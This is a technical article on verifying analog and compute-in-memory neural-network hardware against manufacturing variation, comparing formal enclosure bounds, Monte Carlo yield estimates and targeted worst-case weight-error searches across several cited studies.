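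The model for shared variation has two dominant parameters, so its three-sigma set contains about 99.5% of chips. The mismatch model has one noise symbol per neuron, or 11 for the Iris network and 20 for the fully connected digit network. If each limit is three sigma of that neuron's own error, the sets contain 97.1% and 94.7% of chips. A model with a separate error for each of the digit network's 2,060 connections would describe the circuit better, but its three-sigma set would contain only 0.4% of chips.

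The shares for the mismatch model may be too high. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2025) choose the error limits so that the model covers a given range of outputs from a circuit with two connected neurons. Suppose each neuron has an independent error with a sigma of 3%. The combined error then has a sigma of 4.2%, so three sigma is 12.7%. Two limits of about 6.4% add up to 12.7%, but 6.4% is only 2.1 sigma for each neuron. In a network of 20 neurons, about half of all chips would then have at least one error outside its limit.

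### Why chips outside the set may still pass

Graeb (2021) remarks in *Mathematical Methods of Circuit Design* that people talk about "x-sigma design" but hardly anyone can explain what it means when there are many parameters. He defines the acceptance region as the set of all parameter combinations that meet the specification. A successful proof shows that the variation set lies inside this region. The yield is therefore at least the share of chips whose parameters fall in the variation set, but the acceptance region may be much larger than that set.

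Graeb's own answer is to count sigmas at the output. Suppose an output is the sum of a nominal value and 20 independent normal errors, and the specification sets a lower limit. Instead of a box with a separate range for each parameter, take an ellipsoid, which limits all the deviations jointly. If we measure each deviation in units of its own sigma, the ellipsoid becomes a ball, and a chip lies inside a ball of size 3 if

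√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₀²) ≤ 3

Within this ball, the sum can deviate by at most three of its own standard deviations. If the worst chip in the ball just meets the limit, only chips with an output more than three standard deviations below nominal fail. That is 0.13% of chips, so the yield is 99.87%. But the ball contains only 1.7% of chips. Most chips fall outside it because 20 ordinary errors add up to a large distance from nominal, even though they partly cancel in the output.

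A three-sigma box contains this ball, so a proof for the box implies at least the same yield, regardless of the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters, the box contains 6.7% of chips, but a proof for it would imply a yield of at least 99.87%.

The result requires the output to be linear in the errors. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey of methods for making decisions under uncertainty, gives a related bound that doesn't require normal distributions. Suppose the errors are independent, symmetric and bounded, and Ω is measured in units of each error's largest possible value. If a linear requirement is met throughout an ellipsoid of size Ω, then the probability of meeting it is at least 1 − e^(−Ω²/2). For Ω = 3, this is 98.9%.

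A neural network satisfies the linearity condition only approximately. In the mismatch model, the correct digit's lead over a rival is nearly linear in the errors as long as they are small and no hidden neuron changes sign. The correct digit has to beat nine rivals, and Graeb gets a lower bound on the overall yield by adding up the losses from each requirement. Nine losses of 0.13% leave a yield of at least 98.8%. This is a reasonable estimate for the small networks in the 2025 paper, but proving it would require a bound on the nonlinear part, including for chips far outside the set.

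### Simulated outputs inside the enclosure

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2025) counted how many of their Monte Carlo outputs fell inside the enclosures. The table gives calculated shares of chips in the set. The calculation assumes that each neuron has one independent, normally distributed error, and that the set includes errors up to the stated number of standard deviations.

| Network and method | Chips in 1-sigma set | Outputs in enclosure | Chips in 3-sigma set | Outputs in enclosure |
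|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, zonotope | 1.5% | 88.66% | 97.1% | 99.99% |
| Iris, decision diagram | 1.5% | 87.83% | 97.1% | 99.78% |
| MNIST, zonotope | 0.05% | 93.71% | 94.7% | 99.99% |
| MNIST, decision diagram | 0.05% | 93.69% | 94.7% | 99.94% |

At one sigma, the enclosures contain around 90% of the outputs, although hardly any chip has all its errors within the limits. For example, suppose an output is the sum of two currents, each with an independent error with a sigma of 1 nA. The one-sigma set limits each error to ±1 nA, so the enclosure for the sum extends 2 nA either side of nominal. A chip with errors of 1.5 and −0.8 nA is outside the set, but its sum is off by only 0.7 nA. Overall, 47% of chips lie in the set and 84% of the sums lie in the enclosure. The difference between these shares grows with more neurons, because independent errors rarely all push the output the same way.

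Approximations in the calculation also enlarge the enclosure. On both networks, the zonotopes are looser than the decision diagrams and contain slightly more outputs. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence of a good model, because an enclosure that allowed every possible current would contain all the outputs but be useless for proving anything.

For a verified input, every output in the enclosure gives the correct class, so a chip whose output falls there classifies the input correctly even if its parameters lie outside the set. The proof does not give the share of such chips, which is estimated by random simulation. For one Iris flower, the three-sigma enclosure contained all 1,000 simulated outputs. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of chips could still produce an output outside it.

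### Simulated outputs outside the enclosure

In the 2026 paper on shared variation, the three-sigma enclosures contained between 97.77% and 99.51% of the simulated outputs. If the two dominant parameters are independent and normal, 99.46% of chips lie in the three-sigma set, and a model that conforms to the circuit must enclose the outputs of all of them. At most 0.54% of outputs should then fall outside, but in the worst case 2.23% did. In a run of 1,000 samples, that is about 22 outputs when no more than 5 or 6 would be expected, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

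There are several possible explanations:

- The nearly 50 transistor parameters that the model summarises in a remainder may sometimes have a larger effect than the remainder allows.
- The single remainder symbol that all the weights appear to share may leave out some real chips.
- The third-degree polynomials may fit poorly near the ends of the range.
- The foundry's distributions may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so that fewer chips lie in the set than the calculation assumes.

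The published percentages do not distinguish between these causes, but the designer can narrow them down by looking up the parameters the simulator drew for each outlying sample. If either of the two dominant parameters was outside its limits, the outlying output is compatible with the proof. If both were within their limits, the model's treatment of the remaining variation is incomplete.

The mismatch results are less concerning because at most 0.22% of outputs fell outside the three-sigma enclosures, compared with the 3% to 5% of chips outside the set. A user can widen the limits until the model conforms to the available simulations, but more simulations may produce new outliers, and widening the limits reduces the number of inputs verified.

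### The claim that 95% of circuits are usable

The 2026 paper reports that verified accuracy at two sigma is competitive with the nominal network's accuracy. It concludes that about 95% of the circuits can go into production and only about 5% may be faulty.

The 95% figure is the share of chips within two sigma when one normally distributed parameter varies. The share falls to 91% for two independent parameters, and to 87% if the remainder also has an independent two-sigma limit. The 95% figure would be right only if the two dominant parameters always moved together and the remainder never exceeded its limit.

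A larger problem is that verified accuracy is a share of inputs, while the conclusion is about chips. The method checks every input against the same variation set, so if it verifies 71 of 100 digits, every chip in the set classifies at least those 71 correctly. The published verified accuracies therefore imply the following guarantees under the fitted model, assuming two independent parameters and a remainder that stays within its limit.

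| Chips covered | Iris, correct out of 75 | MNIST, correct out of 100 | MNIST convolutional, correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal chip only | 69 | 87 | 93 |
| At least 47% (1 sigma) | at least 66 | at least 78 | at least 81 |
| At least 91% (2 sigma) | at least 62 | at least 71 | at least 64 |
| At least 99.5% (3 sigma) | at least 36 | at least 59 | at least 28 |

The specification determines whether a chip that gets 71 digits right is usable. If the buyer accepts 70% accuracy on these test images, the result supports a yield of at least 91% for the fully connected network. None of the sets in the table establishes that even one manufactured chip would meet a 90% requirement. For the convolutional network, the guaranteed 64 correct digits is well below the nominal 93.

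These are lower bounds, so the actual yield may be much higher. The paper says only that circuits outside the set "may be faulty", so some of them may work, and chips inside the set may well classify some of the unverified inputs correctly. Finding out how many chips reach a given accuracy would require counting them, for example by running the whole test set on each of several thousand random chips drawn from the fitted model.

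### A claim about a set and a claim about a distribution

With S for the variation set and b for the bound on the failure probability, the two kinds of result have the following form.

Verification: every p in S meets the specification.

Monte Carlo: with 95% confidence, a chip drawn from the foundry's distribution fails with a probability of at most b.

The first statement covers every chip inside S and no chip outside it. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) describes a similar limit in a related field. Robust optimisation looks for decisions that satisfy their constraints for every value in an uncertainty set, and it assumes that the decision maker is fully responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the actual data lie in that set. If S ends at 3 sigma, a chip at 2.99 sigma has a guarantee and a practically identical chip at 3.01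 sigma has none.

The Monte Carlo result covers the whole distribution, including chips at five or six sigma, but it allows up to a fraction b of all chips to fail. The number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of model parameters, whereas a variation set that holds 99% of chips has to grow with every added parameter.

An error in the assumed distribution also affects the two results differently. Suppose the foundry discovers that every sigma is 20% larger than its model assumed. A proof for the old three-sigma range is still valid, but that range now extends to only 2.5 sigma. With two parameters, the share of chips inside it falls from 99.5% to 97.5%, and with 20 it falls from 95% to 78%. The Monte Carlo bound no longer applies because the samples came from the wrong distribution, so the designer has to draw new samples or reweight the old ones.

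Some quantities have no distribution. Graeb calls supply voltage and temperature "range parameters" because the specification requires each chip to work throughout a given range. His example is a mobile phone that works in summer but not in winter, which counts as faulty no matter how rarely its owner goes out in the cold. A Monte Carlo study that drew one random temperature for each chip would pass many such phones. It should instead find the worst temperature for each sampled chip and count the chip as good only if it works at that temperature. For these parameters, the specification requires a result that covers every value in the range.

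## Can small variations combine into a failure that sampling does not find?

A Monte Carlo bound allows a small fraction of chips to fail and does not limit how badly they fail. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) searched directly for the worst case on compute-in-memory hardware, which is the lowest accuracy a network can have while every weight stays within its programming tolerance.

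### The limit on each weight

The tolerance comes from write-verify programming, the repeated writing and checking of each memory device until its error is below a chosen limit. Each device in the study stores two bits, so an 8-bit weight takes four devices, whose values count 1, 4, 16 and 64 times. If each device can be off by 0.1 of a step, the weight can be off by 0.1 × 85 = 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the largest weight. This fits the limit of ±0.03 per weight that Yan and colleagues use, if the largest weight is 1. (They also give the device limit as 0.06, which would reduce the weight limit to 0.02.)

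The limit on weight error is the same for large and small weights, so a weight of 0.1 can be off by 30% and a weight of zero can become 0.03. In the current-mirror neuron, smaller weights have smaller errors, so the results below do not apply to it directly.

### The search

The computer looks for the combination of weight errors that leaves the fewest test images correctly classified. It cannot use that count to guide the search, because a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the count unchanged. It therefore uses the lead of the correct output over its strongest rival, counted as zero once an image is misclassified. The lead responds to small changes in the weights, so gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, can reduce it step by step. (The 2022 paper prints this score with the sign reversed, which would make the search improve accuracy.) The full expression to minimise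 is

c · (sum of the leads over all images) + (largest weight error − 0.03)

A larger c favours low accuracy over small errors. A binary search finds the largest c that keeps every error within 0.03.

The table compares the result with 100,000 Monte Carlo samples and with an attack from security research that looks for small, damaging changes to the weights. CIFAR-10 has 10 image classes, Tiny ImageNet has 200, and ImageNet has 1,000.

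| Network and images | Accuracy without errors | Lowest of 100,000 samples | Weight attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
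| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The search was also much faster than sampling, taking 5.5 minutes instead of 15 hours for LeNet and 64 hours instead of 218 days for VGG-16.

Most of the attack's results match the accuracy of random guessing, while the search finds lower accuracies. The worst LeNet classifies nearly all digits other than 1 as a 1, and most 1s as a 2 or a 3. Its average confidence is 0.90 when it is wrong and 0.47 when it is right, so a system that discarded uncertain answers would keep mostly wrong ones.

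The two LeNet results are consistent. By the 3/n rule, at most about 3 in 100,000 chips should fall below 97.34% accuracy, provided the errors follow the sampled distribution. The search shows that a chip with 7.35% accuracy is possible within the same tolerances. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the same group, describes worst-case errors approaching 100% on representative networks while the average over 100,000 samples looks converged, which can happen when no sample comes near the worst combination of variations.

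### Why the search is neither sampling nor proof

A designer can confirm a failure found by the search by running the network once with the same weight errors, or, if the circuit is small enough, by simulating it at transistor level. But the search doesn't estimate how likely the failure is, and it may miss a worse one. Yan, Hu and Shi (2023), in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, tried a faster version that moves every weight by a fixed step in the direction that reduces the score. It reduced ConvNet's accuracy to 1.51%, well below the 4.27% that the 2022 paper had reported as the worst case.

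A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. This matters when designers use the search to test a remedy. Yan and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst weight errors the search can find at each step. After this training, the lowest accuracy the search found for LeNet was 98.26%. That may be close to the true minimum, or the network may have learned to resist this particular search. The remedy did much less for larger networks. For ResNet-18, the lowest accuracy found was 34.84% on CIFAR-10 and 7.41% on Tiny ImageNet.

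More precise programming helps too, but the limits have to be very tight. To keep the worst accuracy loss found below 5 percentage points, LeNet needed a limit of 0.009, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needed 0.005 and ConvNet needed 0.003. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy still fell below 20% at 0.001. Programming to such limits takes far longer than programming to the usual 0.03.

### How likely is such a chip?

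The same group later played down these failures. In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators* (2023), Yan, Qin and colleagues put the probability of the worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and consider it safe to ignore in ordinary environments. They credit the figure to the 2022 paper, which doesn't contain it, but a number of this size is easy to derive. Suppose the failure requires 333 particular weights to err in the harmful direction. If each does so independently with a probability of one half, the chance is 2⁻³³³, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In the worst combination for LeNet, far more than 333 of its tens of thousands of weights have errors, though many have none.

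This is the probability of one pattern, but a chip could fail without matching it exactly. Suppose 10,000 weights matter equally, all their errors have the same size, and the network collapses once the net harm reaches a tenth of the maximum. That takes 5,500 harmful errors and 4,500 helpful ones. If the errors are independent, the number of harmful ones averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. Reaching 5,500 is therefore a ten-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about 10⁻²³. This is far higher than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but still too low for any factory to ever make such a chip.

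Random sampling can find smaller accuracy losses without a targeted search. Random errors alone reduced one ConvNet sample to 60.12% accuracy.

Yan and colleagues recommend testing every programmed chip in safety-critical applications instead of relying on random samples. A chip that misclassifies over 90% of images would fail such a test within a few images. The test cannot detect errors that develop later, as conductances drift in use.

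### Errors that move together

The probabilities are tiny only if the errors are independent. The 2022 paper acknowledges that fabrication defects cause both local and chip-wide correlations but, as a proof of concept, treats every device as independent. In the example with 10,000 weights, a shared cause that raised the probability of each error being harmful from 50% to 55% would be enough to produce the failure, because the average chip with that cause would have 5,500 harmful errors.

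However, the shared cause has to match the harmful pattern. A process that raises every conductance does not reproduce a pattern that raises some weights and lowers others. The direction of shared drift also affects how much accuracy is lost. *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), which describes a simulator for compute-in-memory hardware, compares random drift with drift towards the highest or lowest conductance in an eight-layer image classifier. Drift towards the lowest conductance reduced accuracy more than random drift did, while drift towards the highest reduced it less.

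Correlation also makes a failure easier to find by sampling. If one shared number determines the drift of the whole chip and 1% of its values cause a collapse, a few hundred samples will almost certainly include one of those values. The 100,000 samples in the 2022 study could not have revealed such a failure, because their errors were independent.

### An independent test on optical hardware

*Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication by another group. The team simulated a processor that uses light for part of the computation in a neural operator, a network that learns to solve physical equations. The hardware has 32 variation parameters, such as alignment and focus, with eight in each of four layers. The team tested 120 models, one for each combination of four tasks, six training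 methods and five random starts.

For every model, the search found a device within tolerance whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the highest error among 1,000 random devices. For four models the team drew 100,000 random devices, and the highest error among them was still only 47% to 68% of the error found by the search. The difference can be large enough to put a device outside its specification. In 11 of 39 heat-exchanger models, no random device had an error above 1% in the mean pressure, but the device found by the search did.

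These gaps are much smaller than those for compute-in-memory, probably because there are far fewer parameters. Roy and colleagues give a rough formula for D equally important parameters and N samples, in which the worst possible device's error exceeds the mean by about √(3D/(2 ln N)) times as much as the worst sampled device's error does. This factor is 2.6 for 32 parameters and 1,000 samples, and would be 36 for 10,000 weights and 100,000 samples. The formula assumes that the parameters' contributions to the error add up, and Roy and colleagues present it only as intuition.

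The team also tested correlated errors by giving all four layers the same eight parameter values. The error found by search was then at most 1.44 times the worst of 200 random devices, compared with up to 3.10 times before. On two of the tasks, the error found by search hardly changed, and the gap shrank because random sampling found worse devices. This is consistent with correlation making bad combinations more common, although sharing the values also changes which devices are possible.

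Roy and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of random devices and devices found by a short gradient search. Because testing a remedy only with the search used in training is a weak test, they also attacked the models with other search methods. This training gave the lowest errors in all 20 comparisons. They also computed a formal upper bound on the error for two models. At full tolerance, the true worst case lies between the highest error found and this bound, which was at least 600 million times as high.

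The argument for considering improbable devices is that a manufactured device sits at one fixed point within its tolerances, and that this point is unknown rather than random. If the tolerance is read as a guarantee, it has to cover the worst point. This argument is convincing for a few alignment parameters whose distribution nobody knows, but much weaker for thousands of memory cells if measurements show that their errors are independent.

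### The accuracy that all but the worst chips exceed

Yan, Qin and colleagues propose a more practical target, the k-th percentile performance, which is the accuracy that only the worst k% of chips fall below. For k = 1, they simulate 10,000 chips, sort them by accuracy and take the hundredth from the bottom. They report a 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 percentage points. A designer who only needs to show that at most 1% of chips fall below a fixed accuracy can use about 300 samples, provided that none of them falls below it.

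Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme combinations "may be exceedingly rare" and prefer the percentile because it is stable and engineers can act on it. But the percentile doesn't reflect how badly the worst 1% of chips perform. In a production run of a million chips, 10,000 could be useless without changing the result, so a safety-critical product would need a much lower percentile and correspondingly more samples.

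Yan, Qin and colleagues raise first-percentile accuracy by changing how the network is trained. Designers commonly add random Gaussian errors to the weights during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. The new method, TRICE, uses right-censored noise instead, which replaces any draw above a threshold with the threshold itself. The group reports that TRICE improves first-percentile accuracy over training with Gaussian noise by up to 26.01% for ResNet-18 and 25.09% for the smaller VGG-8, both on CIFAR-10. The gains disappear when device errors are very small or so large that no method works. The simulated device errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 steps per device and no upper limit, so this hardware is much noisier than the hardware in the worst-case study.

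The theory behind the method is doubtful. It says the noise should have a non-zero average because this makes the loss (the training measure of error) steeper around the trained weights, which supposedly improves the worst percentile. The derivation approximates the Gaussian distribution as flat, and the conclusion fails for an actual Gaussian. Suppose a Gaussian weight error z, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, raises the loss by z². The loss then rises by more than 6.6 on only 1% of chips. With an added slope, so that the loss changes by z² + 2z, that threshold increases to 10.1.

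The experiments also censor the noise at two standard deviations, which affects 2.3% of draws and moves the average by less than 0.01 standard deviations. TRICE tunes the size of its noise during training, while the usual Gaussian method uses noise of the same size as the device errors. That tuning may account for much of the gain.

Yan, Hu and Shi (2023) combined censored noise with adversarial training and reported up to 33% higher accuracy under the worst errors their search could find. Their baselines need checking because the 2022 and 2023 papers give different worst-case accuracies for what appears to be the same experiment, ordinary training with random noise. The 2022 paper lists 18.58% for LeNet and 63.71% for ConvNet, while the 2023 paper lists 81.58% for LeNet and 3.71% for ConvNet.

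## How pessimistic are the formal bounds?

A targeted search may miss the worst chip and give too optimistic a result, but a sound formal bound can only be too pessimistic about its model. This can happen in two ways. First, the enclosure may include outputs that no chip in the variation set produces, because the calculation replaces curves with straight lines or drops dependencies between values. Second, the variation set may include combinations of parameters that practically never occur.

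Suppose a specification requires an output above 0.5. The enclosure extends down to 0.40, the worst chip in the variation set gives 0.45, and all but one chip in a billion give more than 0.60. A better calculation can raise the bound to at most 0.45, which is still too low, so a proof would require a smaller variation set.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose N equal currents flow into a node, each with an independent error of standard deviation s. A three-sigma box lets every error reach 3s at the same time, so the total error can reach 3sN. On real chips most of the errors cancel. The variances of independent errors add up, which gives the total a standard deviation of s√N. Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues (2021), in *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators*, use the same rule for memory arrays, where the expected squared error of a column is N times that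 of a single cell. Measured in standard deviations of the output, the box therefore reaches

3sN / (s√N) = 3√N

If all N currents share one error, their deviations don't cancel. The total then has a standard deviation of sN, so the box extends to 3sN/(sN) = 3 standard deviations.

| Number of currents | Reach of the box, independent errors | Reach of the box, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
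| 10 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 30 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 3 |

If the errors are normal, their sum exceeds 30 standard deviations with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁷. A verifier that covers this case may reject a design that would never fail in practice, even if its enclosure is exact. With two independent shared parameters of equal effect, the box reaches only 3√2, or about 4.2, standard deviations. Set-based verification therefore suits shared variation much better than device mismatch.

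Real errors are rarely equal. If the i-th error contributes cᵢ to the output's standard deviation on its own, the box reaches

3 · (|c₁| + … + |c_N|) / √(c₁² + … + c_N²)

The ratio of the worst-case bound to the standard deviation of the output error lies between 3, when one weight's error dominates, and 3√N, when all N errors are equal. For 10 weights of size 1 and 90 of size 0.1, all with the same input, the ratio is 30 if every weight has the same absolute error and 17 if each error is proportional to its weight. In the proportional case, the standard deviation also falls to a third. Xiao and colleagues recommend hardware in which conductances are proportional to the weights, because most weights in a trained network are small and programming errors typically grow with conductance. The lower ratio and smaller spread would also make such a design easier to verify.

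The mismatch formula from 2025 has only one noise symbol per neuron, but it can still have the same problem when a neuron has many connections. In the small digit network, the lead of one output over another depends on 12 symbols, so the box reaches at most 3√12, or about 10, standard deviations of the model's output. However, the formula's error factor comes from a circuit with a single connection between two neurons. Suppose a neuron receives 100 equal currents, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 3%. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.3%, but the formula allows an error of 9%, which is again 30 standard deviations. A single factor is appropriate for errors in the neuron's input transistor, which carries the whole sum, but for errors in the separate weight transistors it would have to shrink as the number of connections grows.

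### Verified accuracy

For shared variation, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) report the following verified accuracies.

| Variation set | Breast Cancer | Iris | MNIST | MNIST, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal accuracy) | 98% | 92% | 87% | 93% |
| 1 sigma | 96% | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| 2 sigma | 95% | 83% | 71% | 64% |
| 3 sigma | 27% | 48% | 59% | 28% |

The Iris figures come from 75 test inputs and the others from 100 each.

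The tumour classifier drops from 95% to 27% when the limits grow by half. This sudden drop may occur because many inputs produce similar outputs, so that their enclosures reach the decision threshold of 0.5 at about the same sigma level.

Improbable combinations of parameter values probably explain little of the loss in this table. The model has two dominant parameters and a remainder, so for a linear response the box reaches at most 3√3, or about 5.2, standard deviations. The unverified inputs must mostly be due to loose enclosures or to chips near the edge of the set that actually misclassify them. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the simulated chips, which would help separate these causes.

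At three sigma, 28 digits that the nominal MNIST network classifies correctly remain unverified. A designer could test each one with the fitted model by trying a million combinations of the three parameters. This would take about three seconds per digit, or a minute and a half for all 28. If any combination gives the wrong digit, no verifier could prove that input for this variation set. If none does, the enclosure is probably too loose.

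For mismatch, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2025) report that the nominal Iris network classifies 69 of 75 flowers correctly. They verified 59 of those 69 with zonotopes and 63 with decision diagrams. For the digits, they verified 74 of the 87 that the nominal network classifies correctly, using zonotopes. They don't state whether these counts use the one-sigma or the three-sigma limits, so the counts can't be compared directly with the 2026 figures.

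Assuming both methods used the same limits, only the enclosure changed, so the four additional flowers show the effect of a loose enclosure. The cause is still unknown for the six flowers that neither method verified. The Iris network has 8 hidden neurons, so the lead over one rival class depends on 10 noise symbols. Checking all 1,024 combinations of their extreme values for both rivals would settle the question exactly for this model.

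The unverified inputs are concentrated in classes that are hard to tell apart. Both methods verified all 26 setosa flowers, and every failure was a versicolor or a virginica. Among the digits, 8 of the 13 failures were fours and eights. When the correct class leads by only a little, the input is hard to verify, and some real chips are also more likely to misclassify it.

An unverified input may still be classified correctly on every chip. Research on altered images shows how large this uncertainty can be. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training methods, includes an MNIST network that classified 98.95% of the images correctly even when an attacker could change every pixel by up to a tenth of its range. The network's verified accuracy was almost 0%. Because the attack can miss failures, the true accuracy under such changes lies somewhere between the two figures.

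### The low score of the convolutional network

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) describe convolutional networks as more robust to process variation, because a convolution has far fewer weights than a full matrix multiplication. At one sigma, the convolutional network's verified accuracy is 81%, compared with 78% for the fully connected one. But the convolutional network falls behind at two sigma, and its 28% at three sigma is the second-lowest score in the table.

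The paper's claim of robustness refers to the spread of the outputs, which is small in its example. But classification depends on how large the spread is relative to the correct output's lead over the other outputs. Dividing all outputs by ten would shrink both the spread and the lead tenfold, so no classification would become safer.

The argument about the number of weights also applies only to the first layer, where the filter has 49 weights. If the filter produces 64 values, the next layer connects them to 64 neurons through 4,096 weights, and the output layer adds 640. That makes 4,785 weights in total, compared with 2,060 in the fully connected network.

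Depth is another likely reason. The convolutional network and the tumour classifier, the only two with three layers, have the lowest scores at three sigma. A third layer multiplies the shared unknowns together once more and adds another round of ReLU approximations. Widening the limits from two to three sigma makes a term with the square of an unknown 2.25 times larger and a term with its cube 3.4 times larger. The enclosures of these two networks also contain the highest shares of simulated outputs, which is consistent with their being looser. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only four networks, and a deeper network may also be more sensitive to real variation.

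### An exact worst case for a memory array

The enclosure can be exact if the problem is small enough. In a 2025 paper from the University of Bremen, *Formal Verification of Error Bounds for Resistive-Switching-based Multilevel Matrix-Vector Multipliers*, Coşkun, Jha and colleagues compute the exact worst-case error of one column in a compute-in-memory array.

The weights w and inputs x are whole numbers, such as 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the correct result y is the sum of all the products w·x. In the hardware, a converter turns the column's total current into a number. The conductances and voltages may lie anywhere within given limits. The task is to find the largest difference between y and the converter's result over all weights, inputs and variations.

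The variations are easy to handle because more current never lowers the converter's result. For any given weights and inputs, the largest error therefore occurs with every conductance and voltage at its maximum or every one at its minimum. The difficulty is the number of weight and input combinations, which is 8³², or about 10²⁹, for 32 cells with four weight levels and inputs that are either on or off.

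Dynamic programming avoids trying them all by solving small problems first and storing the answers. For every number of cells n and every correct result y, the program stores in a table the highest total current that n cells can produce when the correct result is y. To fill in an entry for a larger group, it tries every way of dividing the cells and the result between two smaller groups, adds their stored currents and keeps the highest sum. A second table does the same for the lowest currents. The program then compares each possible y with the converter's results for the highest and lowest currents.

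The table shows the run times on a laptop processor for weights and inputs from 0 to 3, with conductances and voltages that can each be off by 1%. The last column gives the worst error in standard deviations, assuming the errors are independent and 1% is three standard deviations.

| Cells | Every combination | Ignoring the order of cells | Dynamic programming | Worst error | In standard deviations |
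|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,751 s | 0.08 s | 0.09 s | 1.81 | 13 |
| 20 | over 24 h | 2.05 s | 1.36 s | 3.62 | 19 |
| 40 | over 24 h | 204 s | 20 s | 7.24 | 27 |
| 80 | over 24 h | 3.23 h | 331 s | 14.47 | 38 |

For weights and inputs from 0 to 7, dynamic programming took 40 seconds on a column of 20 cells, while the method that ignores order had not finished after 24 hours. The published algorithm's run time grows as N⁴. Adding one cell at a time, instead of combining groups of every size, would give the same answer and reduce the growth to N².

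When the number of cells doubles, the worst-case error also doubles, but the standard deviation of the total error grows only by a factor of 1.4 if the cells' errors are independent. The calculation is exact, so the bounds are pessimistic only because of the cases they cover. If all the cells instead shared one conductance error and one voltage error, the same bounds would be about 4 standard deviations from nominal for every column length.

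Coşkun and colleagues also apply the method to a real 32-by-32 array of floating-gate transistors, using conductances measured after manufacture. Inputs are on or off and weights run from 0 to 3, so correct results range from 0 to 96.

| Assumption about the conductances | Worst error |
|---|---|
| Measured range | 96 |
| Within 10% of nominal | 20.29 |
| Exactly nominal | 11.35 |
| Exactly nominal, highest level lowered from 4.98 to 3.45 µS | 4.08 |

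With the measured range, the error can cover the entire scale. The lowest measured conductance is zero for every weight level, so the bound has to allow for a column in which all 32 cells are dead and the result is 0 instead of 96. Coşkun and colleagues conclude that the technology is not ready for safety-critical applications that need error bounds. But the measured range describes the worst single cells, and the bound applies it to the whole column at once. If 1% of cells were dead, independently of each other, the probability that all 32 cells in a column were dead would be 10⁻⁶⁴.

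In the 10% case, the worst combination has 25 weights at the highest level, 7 at zero, all inputs on, and all conductances at the same end of their range. If the errors are independent and 10% is three sigma, the total current would be 15 standard deviations from nominal.

The error of 11.35 with exact conductances comes from the uneven spacing of the levels, not from variation. For example, with two cells and both inputs on, a correct result of 3 can come from weights 3 and 0, whose nominal conductances of 4.98 and 0.23 µS give 5.21 µA at 1 volt, or from weights 2 and 1, which give only 3.33 µA. A converter that receives only the total current cannot turn both into 3. Lowering the highest level makes the spacing nearly even and reduces the worst error to 4.08. Every chip with the original levels makes these errors, but a given trained network may never use the worst combination of weights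 and inputs. Fixing the weights to those of the actual network would remove that part of the pessimism.

The absolute values may be unreliable because the converter formula printed in the paper doesn't reproduce them. For the combination listed as the worst when conductances are exact, the formula gives an error of 22.5 instead of 11.35. The effect of uneven levels does not depend on this formula.

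### Tighter calculations

Splitting the variation set tightened the bound on 0.2α + 0.04α², and it also leaves fewer ReLUs whose input has an uncertain sign. Splitting works best with few parameters, because halving the range of each of three shared unknowns gives 8 parts, while halving the range of each of 20 mismatch symbols gives about a million.

Better set representations and tighter ReLU approximations also help, but with diminishing returns. Krukowski and colleagues compared three methods on images near the boundary between two classes. They sampled 1,000 random points and used the range of the outputs as a minimum for the true output range. On networks trained in the ordinary way, interval arithmetic soon gave uninformative class probability bounds of 0 to 1. Affine arithmetic, which calculates with zonotopes, gave bounds close to the sampled range. The third method used a more elaborate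 representation and gave nearly identical bounds, but was too slow for the larger networks.

Neither improvement removes the factor of √N, because splitting and tighter approximations still cover every combination in the variation set.

### Limits on the total deviation

Gorissen and colleagues describe sets that leave out the corners of the box, where many errors reach their limits together. One set is the intersection of the box with a ball, which limits the sum of the squared errors. Another uses a budget, which limits the sum of their absolute values. With a budget of 30, 30 errors can reach their limits if all the others are zero.

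The probability bound for ellipsoids and linear requirements also applies to this ball, and a similar bound applies to the budget. With N independent errors, each scaled so that its limit is 1, keeping the probability of a violation below a chosen ε requires a ball of radius √(2·ln(1/ε)) or a budget of √(2N·ln(1/ε)). For 100 equal errors and ε = 1%, the box allows a total error of 100, while the ball and the budget both allow 30.3.

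*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) makes the same argument against requiring safety over the whole box. A design that meets this requirement has a violation probability of zero, far below the accepted ε, and in many cases no such design exists.

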